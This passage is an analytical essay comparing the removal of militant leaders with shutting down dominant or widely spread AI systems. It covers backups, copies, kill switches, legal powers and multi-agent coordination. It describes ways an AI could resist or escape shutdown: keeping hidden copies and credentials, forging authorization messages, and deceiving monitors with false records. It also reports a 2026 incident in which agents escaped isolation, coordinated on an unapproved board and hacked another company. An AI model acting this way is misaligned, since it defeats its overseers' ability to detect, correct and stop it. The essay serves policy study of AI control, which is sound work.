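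Imagine 10,000 identical copies of an AI running in 20 data centers, with 500 in each. They have the same goals because they are the same program, but each copy decides for itself what to do, and none commands the others. An attack that destroys one data center removes 5% of the copies, and any of the other 19 centers can supply replacements. The system is centralized in its goals and in nothing else. Small changes to the arrangement give different results:

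| Arrangement | One set of goals | One decision-making process | One location | One irreplaceable component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies in 20 data centers, each deciding for itself | Yes | No | No | No |
| The same copies under one planner, with a spare planner ready elsewhere | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One running system in one building, with a stored backup elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
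| Copies in 20 data centers that stop unless one server keeps authorizing them | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The arrangement with a spare planner is the software version of a star network with a deputy. The arrangement that needs an authorizing server is the only one that a single attack could stop for good. On a map, it looks less centralized than all the others except the independent copies, so an attacker looking for a headquarters might overlook the server.

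Bostrom's idea of a singleton doesn't require an irreplaceable component either. He allows that a singleton could form if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept the same basic values, because he would count them together as one "agency" in a broad sense. Identical copies that each decide for themselves might therefore qualify. He also suggests that a superintelligent machine could rule by enforcing a few background conditions, so discreetly that people would hardly notice it in daily life. People trying to stop such a machine would have trouble finding it, let alone reaching it.

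Shared goals are not enough for coordination, however. Two copies with the same aims might both plan to use the same spare electricity because neither knows what the other is doing. The Quebec separatist cells had a common cause but still couldn't agree on terms for releasing their hostages. An AI that had to outmaneuver governments would probably need some central planning, so a dominant AI with a spare planner is more plausible than one made up of 10,000 independent copies. Its resilience would then depend on whether the spare could take over.

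### Copies as successors

Militant groups have trouble replacing leaders because successors may lack skill, legitimacy, trust or knowledge, or may arrive too late. Replacing an AI with an identical copy would remove some of these obstacles and change others.

Skill is the easiest quality of a leader to replace. Price thinks that few possible successors have the talent to inspire a terrorist group, but a copy of an AI has exactly the abilities of the original. In his essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines companies copying their best engineers, and even whole successful teams, with all their judgment and unwritten know-how. He is only 25% confident that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

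An organization made of copies could still depend on its leader. In the essay, Patel also imagines a central AI that absorbs what specialized copies learn and uses perhaps $100 billion of computing a year to plan for the whole company. If an attack destroyed that hardware, a backup would have the same skill but much less computing power. The specialized copies would survive, but they might be no more able to run the company than a good engineer is today.

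Legitimacy is a harder problem. Price notes that a new leader may differ from the old one in ideology, and that a leader's authority can come from a personal history that suits the group's beliefs. A copy of an AI has the same beliefs and history up to the moment of copying, but so does every other copy, and several of them could have an equal claim to lead.

A simple rule could settle which copy takes charge, such as choosing the lowest-numbered survivor. The rule works only while the copies can communicate. If an attack cuts the connections between data centers, each isolated group might choose its own leader. Engineers who run computer systems across several sites often prevent this by requiring a majority of sites to choose a leader. If 20 data centers split into groups of 11 and 9, the group of 11 can choose a leader, but if they split into groups of 7, 7 and 6, no group can. An attacker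 might therefore stop central planning without destroying any copies, although the copies could still act locally.

A dominant AI might also depend on people, such as power station staff, who would need to know that their orders came from the genuine successor. A secret digital key could prove this. If only one copy of the key existed, that key would be the irreplaceable component, however many copies of the AI there were.

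Trust is an obstacle because militant leaders fear that a trained successor will overthrow them. Patel argues that a firm made of copies would have no principal-agent problem, since every copy would work only for the firm's success. That assumes the copies stay alike. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) discusses emulations, which are software models of particular human brains, and groups of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for shared aims. It considers how copies of one emulation could develop different values as they had different experiences.

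Shulman proposes testing a copy thoroughly, saving it, and repeatedly replacing the working copies with fresh ones made from the saved version before their values have time to change. The same saved version could then supply an army or a police force with billions of loyal members. According to *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the values might fit in a file that is tiny for a large mind, and Shulman sees no reason why using the same file everywhere would take more resources than using different ones. According to the post, however, working out which actions serve those values may take a lot of computation, so copies with identical values could still disagree about what to do.

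An AI that did not trust its copies might decide not to make any, much as Abimael Guzmán prepared no lieutenant to replace him. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) mentions that a singleton unsure of its own stability might avoid developing technologies that could threaten it from within, as a world government might avoid tools useful to rebels. Powerful copies that made their own decisions could be such a threat, so an AI might have a reason to remain irreplaceable.

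Human successors usually struggle to replace what a leader knew. Price quotes a former US Navy intelligence analyst who said that terrorist organizations have relationships rather than organizational charts, and a dead leader takes many of those relationships with him. An AI's backup contains everything the original knew at the last save. If a system saves itself once a day and an attack comes at a random moment, it loses 12 hours of memory on average. Shulman writes that some people would consider this no worse than waking up after a night of drinking with no memory of it. During a conflict, though, the lost memories might include the discovery of the attack and the plan for dealing with it.

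The last obstacle is time. Al-Qaeda took weeks to announce bin Laden's successor, and the GIA once went about five months without an agreed leader. A running copy of an AI could take over almost immediately, but a stored copy would first need suitable hardware.

Hardware could limit how quickly a dominant AI recovers from an attack. Shulman describes a war in which retaliation destroys 90% of a society's members. This would be a catastrophe for people, but a society of self-sacrificing copies might regard it as no worse than routine deletion, since it could replace the lost members as it built new hardware. Growing back from 10% to 100% takes about 3.3 doublings, so recovery would take a little over three weeks if the hardware doubled every week, but more than three years if it doubled every year. In the slower case, an attacker would gain a good deal by destroying data centers, even if a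 successor were in charge within seconds.

It is unclear how well current AI systems can replicate themselves. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that some already can. Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, found significant obstacles to persistent self-replication. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, concludes that small models can replicate in principle, but that a large model can't yet do so by teaching its offspring.

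### The best case for a single point

A new AI system that runs only on its developer's servers resembles a militant group in its first year, when losing a leader does the most damage. It has no copy elsewhere and no successor, and its developer knows where every server is, so shutting those servers down would stop it. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, says a local cutoff is probably "technically trivial" and could be as simple as unplugging a cable. He thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far.

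The developer may be able to stop the AI without turning it off. An AI acts on the world through accounts, passwords and network connections, and whoever provides them can usually withdraw them. A government hunting a militant leader has no comparable power, because it can't cut him off from his followers without finding him or them.

Making more copies doesn't protect a system from a flaw that all of them share. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of working against any given design. If a system has ten backups of ten unrelated designs, the chance of the attack disabling all ten is 0.2<sup>10</sup>, or about one in ten million. If the backups are identical, the chance is 20%, whether there are ten of them or 10,000. Human successors differ from the people they replace, as Israel discovered when Hassan Nasrallah took over Hezbollah, but an attack that worked on one copy of an AI would probably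 work on the next.

Shulman's method of keeping copies loyal makes this worse. If every working copy comes from the same saved version, a flaw in that version returns with each replacement, and an attacker who secretly altered that version could change every copy. Storing it in many places could protect it from destruction, but the system would also have to make sure that nobody had tampered with the version it restored.

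Bostrom's 2005 paper suggests that a superintelligent machine might avoid shared flaws by increasing its internal diversity, if that served its goals. Varied copies are harder to defeat together than identical ones, but they are also harder to trust, because different designs may interpret orders differently or develop different aims. Secret networks face a similar choice between keeping their cells apart for safety and letting them share what they know. A very capable AI would still face this tradeoff, though it might handle it better than any militant group has.

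Governments could also deliberately create a single point at which an AI could be stopped. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-center chip could require a message from the authorities each minute and stop working if the message didn't come. This authorizing-server arrangement would apply to every copy of the AI on such chips, wherever they ran. It would fail if the AI could run on other chips or forge the message. Whoever controlled the message, or broke into the system that sent it, could also shut down a great deal of useful computing.

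### Why a dominant AI would probably have backups

All of this assumes that people can still stop the system, which may not be true of an AI with decisive power. Bostrom argued in a 2012 paper that an AI with almost any goal that extends into the future has a reason to preserve both itself and the goal, since it can help achieve the goal only if it still exists. For software that can copy itself, preserving the goal matters more than preserving any particular machine or program, so the AI might accept losing the copy that an attacker regards as its head. Bostrom expects that it could use spare resources for "backup systems or perimeter defenses."

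Bostrom's argument concerns what an AI has reason to do, and it holds only under certain conditions. An AI whose goal is to finish a task today has little reason to care about surviving until next year. Even an AI with lasting goals might not recognize that it needs a backup, though Bostrom thinks a more intelligent one is more likely to. He adds that knowing what an AI has reason to do doesn't make its methods easy to predict. People might therefore be confident that backups existed without knowing where to look.

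An AI that could take control of the world from governments and rival companies could almost certainly keep a spare copy of itself, which is much easier. It might still have neglected to do so. Shoko Asahara and Guzmán were capable organizers who left no adequate successor, and an AI might have a similar blind spot. Relying on this means hoping that a system clever enough to gain decisive power has overlooked a danger that people have discussed for years.

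If a developer can still end a system by unplugging it, the system doesn't yet hold decisive power over that developer, so it isn't yet unipolar by definition. The premises that the head can be reached and has no successor become less plausible as a system approaches dominance. The argument for a single point of failure could therefore hold for today's systems but not for the dominant AI it is meant to describe.

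### The early window

If a system is easiest to stop when it is young, the best time to stop a dangerous one is when people have the least evidence that it is dangerous. By the time the danger is obvious, it may be too late to stop it.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, examined whether American authorities could shut down an AI that had escaped its operators' control. They list six responses, from the mildest to the most drastic:

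| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect it voluntarily or cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has credentials that no human knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
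| Force network providers to disconnect it | Network companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

One analysis concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut off an AI's electricity. If companies refused to act, the realistic route would be a court order. In two recent events, data centers kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection.

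Colgan and colleagues also describe a case in which the original developer couldn't stop the system even at an early stage. A company licenses a model, adapts it and runs it on rented hardware, so the developer has no control over the result. The AI gives the company false records for several weeks while it breaks into other organizations. This weakens the comparison with a young militant group, because a new system isn't necessarily in one place or under one operator. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so a model could run in many more places than could have produced it.

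They see cutting the power as most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people can identify. They exclude systems that could quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, and warn that pulling the plug would probably fail against those. This condition can be written as

D + O < M,

where D is the time people take to recognize the danger, O is the time they then take to order and carry out a shutdown, and M is the time the system takes to start running somewhere they can't reach. D and M both count from the moment it begins trying to spread, while O counts from the moment people recognize the danger. With false records hiding the problem for 21 days and a shutdown taking 3 more, the authorities succeed if the system needs 30 days to spread. If it needs 14, they are ten days late. An instant shutdown would not have helped, because they needed 21 days just to notice.

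Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals address who should order a shutdown but neglect how anyone would carry it out. In the 14-day example, better arrangements for ordering or carrying out a shutdown would make no difference without earlier detection. Their table treats the failures separately, but they point out that one AI might cause several at once, by deceiving the people who monitor it and by persuading or threatening the people who could shut it down. Adding safeguards helps less if the same deception defeats them all.

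In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents had coordinated on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. The agents weren't stopped immediately, even though they had a single developer. They were far from dominating anything, so the incident is better evidence about how quickly people notice a problem than about whether they could stop a superintelligence. One of the investigators calls it a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and adds that it might be the last. If so, governments that wait for a clearer warning may not get one.

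Governments had not settled who would decide to shut down an AI. In July 2026, two US congressmen introduced a bill to let Washington shut down rogue models in an emergency (Scroxton, *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, 2026). The bill would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. It was still in committee in mid-September. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch that month (Hale, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, 2026). Frazier objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers who want such switches have not made clear who would use them, what they would turn off, or what would justify using them.

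A law of this kind would help most while developers still control the servers. It can require a company to keep a working switch, but that switch wouldn't work on a copy the company doesn't know about. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies need to decide in advance how they will respond, which would shorten O. Kahana also called for better monitoring, which would shorten D.

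### Where the comparison with militant leaders fails

Price's estimates describe militant organizations, whose leaders are always somewhat hard to replace because people can't be copied. An AI with running backups is outside that range, so his hazard ratios can't be used to estimate the probability that shutting it down would work. The more general point that removal succeeds only if the leader matters and is hard to replace still applies.

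In most of the cases researchers have studied, a government with an army and a police force attacked a weaker group that had to hide. A dominant AI, by contrast, would be stronger than its attackers and might control the networks they used to plan the attack. The closest human cases may be attempts to kill dictators, but dictators depend on guards, officials and soldiers who can change sides. An AI staffed by loyal copies of itself would be less exposed to betrayal, though it would share some of this weakness if it still relied on human workers.

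Predictions about copies also concern systems that don't exist. Shulman's argument is about emulated human brains, and Patel's is about companies run entirely by future AIs. Researchers can compare hundreds of militant groups that lost leaders with others that didn't, but they would have no earlier cases of a dominant AI to study. If the first attempt to stop one failed, there might not be a chance to try again.

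Some of the differences favor the people trying to stop an AI. A captured militant may lie or refuse to talk, and his successor will be a different person. Investigators who obtained one copy of an AI could run it repeatedly, examine how it works and test attacks on it, and what they learned would apply to every identical copy. The copy would have to be up to date, and it might behave differently if it detected a test.

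Shutting down an AI is also easier to reverse than killing a leader, because a developer that stops a harmless model can restart it the next day. This makes it easier to justify acting on weak evidence early on, when there is most likely to be a single point at which the AI can be stopped. Even so, Vermeer doubts that companies would do this, because each shutdown disrupts their operations and gives competitors an advantage.

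## Whether many separate AIs would be harder to stop or to bargain with

The fifth premise of the argument about AI is that a distributed AI population has no head whose removal would stop the rest. A population without a head can still be easy to stop. It can also be hard to bargain with, because it may have no member who can make promises for the others. How easy it is to stop or bargain with depends on what it consists of and who runs it.

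### Three kinds of population

A company may run many copies of one model on its own servers. Losing one copy usually makes no difference, because the company can start another. But the company can also halt them all, so the copies count as distributed only to the extent that they have escaped its control.

Different models with different aims have no such controller. If agents from several companies buy, sell and negotiate for different customers, removing one mainly affects the agents that were relying on it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how unconnected agents can depend on the same online tool, so that a fault in the tool reaches all of them. Losing a shared service might therefore do more damage than losing any one of the AIs. To halt all the agents, every company would have to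 switch off its own models, and a company that kept going while its rivals stopped would gain customers.

Models from different companies may also be less independent than they look. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong answers and the models picked one at random, they would agree 33% of the time. This is a reason to doubt that the models would fail separately, although models that make the same mistakes don't necessarily share a weakness that an attacker could use.

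Downloadable models run by unrelated people are the hardest AIs to stop. In October 2026, the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without Mistral's help, which the company advertises as an advantage. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that a reduced version runs on four Nvidia chips. Mistral could remove the download page, but it can't recall copies that people already have, and it may not know who has them.

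| Population | Does losing one member affect the rest? | Can anyone halt all of them? | Can one member bind the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model under one provider | Rarely | The provider, unless copies run elsewhere | No, but the provider can restrict them all |
| Different models with different aims | Only those that rely on it | Only the providers acting together | No |
| Downloadable models run by unrelated operators | Almost never | No one | No |

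All three populations need chips and electricity, so AIs with nothing else in common could still stop at the same time if they relied on the same supplier.

Reid and colleagues sort groups of agents by who governs them instead of by which model they run. One organization may govern every agent, several may share a set of rules, or nobody may be in charge. Sorting by model can mislead us about how easy a group is to halt. A company running five different models could switch them all off, but if a thousand strangers ran the same downloaded model, there might be nobody with the authority to stop them all.

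### How the agents in the July 2026 incident organized themselves

The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from one provider, OpenAI, which had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to share a message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack, according to Wijk and colleagues. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model. Most or all of the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so agents running on different models still worked together.

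Several agents behaved like leaders, though nobody had appointed them. After about ten hours, the agent that founded the main board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and much more of its computing budget left. The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random had received work that traced back to it. But it never ran the whole board. It sent about 20% of all assignments on July 9 and about 5% by July 11, when other agents were coordinating the attack.

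The agents also developed rules. They could veto a plan or ask one another to hold off, though one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead. When the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, heard no objection and took over. The first agent accepted this when it returned. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages so readers could check who sent them.

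Early on July 12 a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, probably because an outside process killed them. They included all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Activity then fell sharply. Decapitation could have caused the fall, but so could the loss of many ordinary agents or the attack's failure to produce the information the agents were seeking. By July 13 a different agent had become an important coordinator of the remaining work.

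An earlier event shows more clearly how such a group can re-form. On July 6 OpenAI replaced the server that held a previous message board, which erased all the messages. The company restarted its tests on July 7, and by the end of July 8 agents had set up two new boards. New copies with similar tasks found similar ways to communicate, so no leader had to survive to rebuild the organization. Messages could also outlast the agents that wrote them. After July 13, a later group of agents found the main board and copied the practice of signing messages. The board did some of what written records do in Jordan's bureaucratized groups.

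The incident counts against part of the fifth premise, since agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another produced several leaders within days. It is unclear whether they depended on those leaders. The investigators used AI systems to analyze most of the material, and those systems made mistakes, so figures such as the share of assignments are rough.

After the incident OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, which stopped every copy under its control. If outsiders had been able to download the model, this would have stopped only some of the copies.

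### Options against AI that has spread worldwide

Some experts worry more about large numbers of AIs than about one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, and one anonymous participant expected people to lose control of millions of interacting agents. Another comment expressed less concern about a sudden leap by the first human-level AI than about many systems that divide up work and act faster than people can supervise. These are individual opinions and don't show how likely such outcomes are.

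*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened an imminent catastrophe. Vermeer concluded that none was likely to be reliable.

One way to try to stop many separate AIs is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, which would send out electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Ordinary buildings would protect some of the equipment inside them. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of a war.

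Another option is to shut down the Internet, though it has few central points to attack. Vermeer thinks the most practical target may be the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organizations that run its top level are headquartered in the United States. But a capable AI might manage without website names. A shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove the remaining copies without using the Internet.

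The last measure is to release specialized programs that delete the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer regards these programs as speculative, and they could get out of control too.

His assessment is good evidence that no one has an emergency switch for AI that has already spread worldwide. It is weaker evidence about less extreme cases, because he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting off a data center's power. He also left out attempts to deter or persuade an AI, although he thinks these are probably essential to an overall strategy.

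The assessment also does little to show that many separate AIs are harder to stop than one. Vermeer's rogue AI could be a single system with copies in many countries, and the same three measures would fail for the same reasons. The difficulty comes mainly from the number of places where the AI runs. However, an Internet shutdown might do more harm to one AI that had to coordinate its copies than to separate AIs that never worked together.

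### Poor coordination and piecemeal containment

A population of AIs that nobody can switch off might still fail to achieve much. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways groups of AIs can go wrong. AIs with the same goal may fail to coordinate, AIs with different goals may come into conflict, and AIs that people want to compete may collude instead. The first two cause accidents in ordinary use, but they would help anyone trying to contain a hostile population. Collusion would make containment harder.

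Current AI agents often coordinate badly. Reid and colleagues cite a study that attributed about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to agents misunderstanding one another, withholding information or drifting off the task. Groups of agents are also easy to infiltrate, as many illicit networks have been. In a game where one side hides its identity, agents playing the deceivers won 70% of the time, although the two sides win about equally often when competent humans play. In another experiment, adding one persuasive but hostile agent to a debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Authorities might use such weaknesses to mislead a hostile group of AIs or turn its members against one another.

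These findings come from games and tests, and newer models may be harder to fool. The July agents also violated their own rules and overwrote one another's work, but hundreds of them still broke into another company's systems. A population of AIs may coordinate too poorly to carry out an elaborate plan and still be able to do harm.

If the members do not defend one another, authorities could remove them a few at a time. Whether this works depends on how fast the population grows. If it grows by a share *g* each month and authorities then remove a share *r*, it shrinks only if

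(1 + g)(1 − r) < 1.

If a population of AIs grows by 10% a month, authorities have to remove more than 9.1% of it each month to shrink it. If they remove 15%, the population halves in about ten months. If the population instead doubles every month, they have to remove more than half of it each month to shrink it. Reid and colleagues discuss the possibility of agents that can copy themselves, obtain computing power and avoid shutdown. A population of such agents could grow much faster than one in which a person has to set up each copy.

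A population of separate AIs could gradually acquire a leader, or at least a few members that the rest depend on. Reid and colleagues point to evidence that more capable agents get better results when they negotiate with other agents. If those agents can spend their gains on more computing power, they may become more capable still and gain further influence. Removing them would then damage the population more than it would have at the start, provided that the authorities could still reach them.

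### What a partial shutdown achieves

Losing one member of a large population changes little because the others continue and can often do the same work. The effect on risk can be just as small. Suppose *n* AIs act independently, and each has a chance *p* of causing a disaster in the next year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

| AIs still running | Chance of a disaster if p = 0.1% | Chance of a disaster if p = 1% |
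|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 999 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |

Shutting down 900 out of 1,000 AIs can greatly reduce the risk of disaster, while shutting down only one has almost no effect. If each AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, shutting down 900 cuts the chance of at least one disaster from 63% to 9.5%. If each has a 1% chance, a disaster remains more likely than not, though the expected number of disasters falls from ten to one.

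Some harms require many AIs to act together, and a partial shutdown could prevent those completely. If an attack needs 400 of the 1,000 AIs, shutting down 700 leaves too few. A shutdown can also give people more time to find the rest. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly note that blocking one essential step lowers the risk from a particular route to catastrophe, although other routes may remain open.

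The calculation assumes that the AIs fail independently and are equally dangerous, and neither is likely to be true. If all 1,000 run the same flawed model, the flaw might cause trouble in all of them or in none. Shutting down 900 would then reduce the amount of damage more than the chance of any damage.

A bigger problem is that some AIs are more dangerous than others, and the operators who obey a shutdown order are probably the more careful ones. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 AIs are dangerous and their operators ignore the order. Shutting down 900 of the other 950 removes none of the danger, and it may remove AIs that people were using to look for the 50. A partial shutdown is more useful if authorities can choose which AIs to stop instead of relying on operators to comply.

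### Who could make a promise for the rest

The PKK's fighters withdrew from Turkey in 1999 because Öcalan told them to, but a government facing many AIs might find nobody with the authority to give such an order. In a RAND exercise, participants advised an imaginary president after learning that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure "without known motives". According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, one of their main needs was to find out who was responsible for the attack. A government that does not know the agents' motives, or whether anyone speaks for them, has no obvious way to offer terms.

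When all the copies run under one provider, the provider can negotiate for them. It can promise that its agents will stop doing something and then change their instructions or switch them off. A single copy can't control the others this way. Its promise might be some evidence of how they would behave, since they share a model, but they may have different instructions and may never learn of the promise. The July agents could not get all their fellow participants to respect a request to hold off.

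If the AIs were different models from different providers, each provider could make promises for its own systems. But agreements become more fragile as the number of parties grows. If 100 independent parties each have a 99% chance of keeping an agreement for a year, the chance that all of them do is only about 37%. Hammond and colleagues list difficulty in making credible commitments as a risk, both among AIs and between AIs and people, and greater transparency as one remedy. An AI that let others inspect how it works might be easier to trust than a human leader, but people would learn nothing from the inspection about AIs that refused.

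It may also be unclear how many parties there are. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, or one for every 88 agents, according to Reid and colleagues. At that ratio, a thousand signatures on an agreement could come from a dozen people, and an agent that broke the agreement could return under another name. Signed messages like those on the July board can prove that the same agent made two statements, but not that it controls anyone else.

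Downloadable models are the extreme case. Mistral can promise to change the next version of its model, but the promise doesn't bind people who already have the current one. They may not know one another, and some may have altered their copies. A government would have to identify all the operators and deal with each one separately.

A unipolar AI that controlled all its copies would be a better bargaining partner in one respect, because it could make them all keep a promise. But nobody would be strong enough to punish it for breaking one. Separate AIs and their operators would have more reason to keep their promises if others could retaliate, and a government could make deals with some of them without needing all of them to agree. It might let an operator keep running an AI in return for regular inspections and help in finding dangerous ones. Such deals would leave the authorities with fewer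 AIs to stop by force, but they would not protect anyone from an AI whose operator refused to take part.
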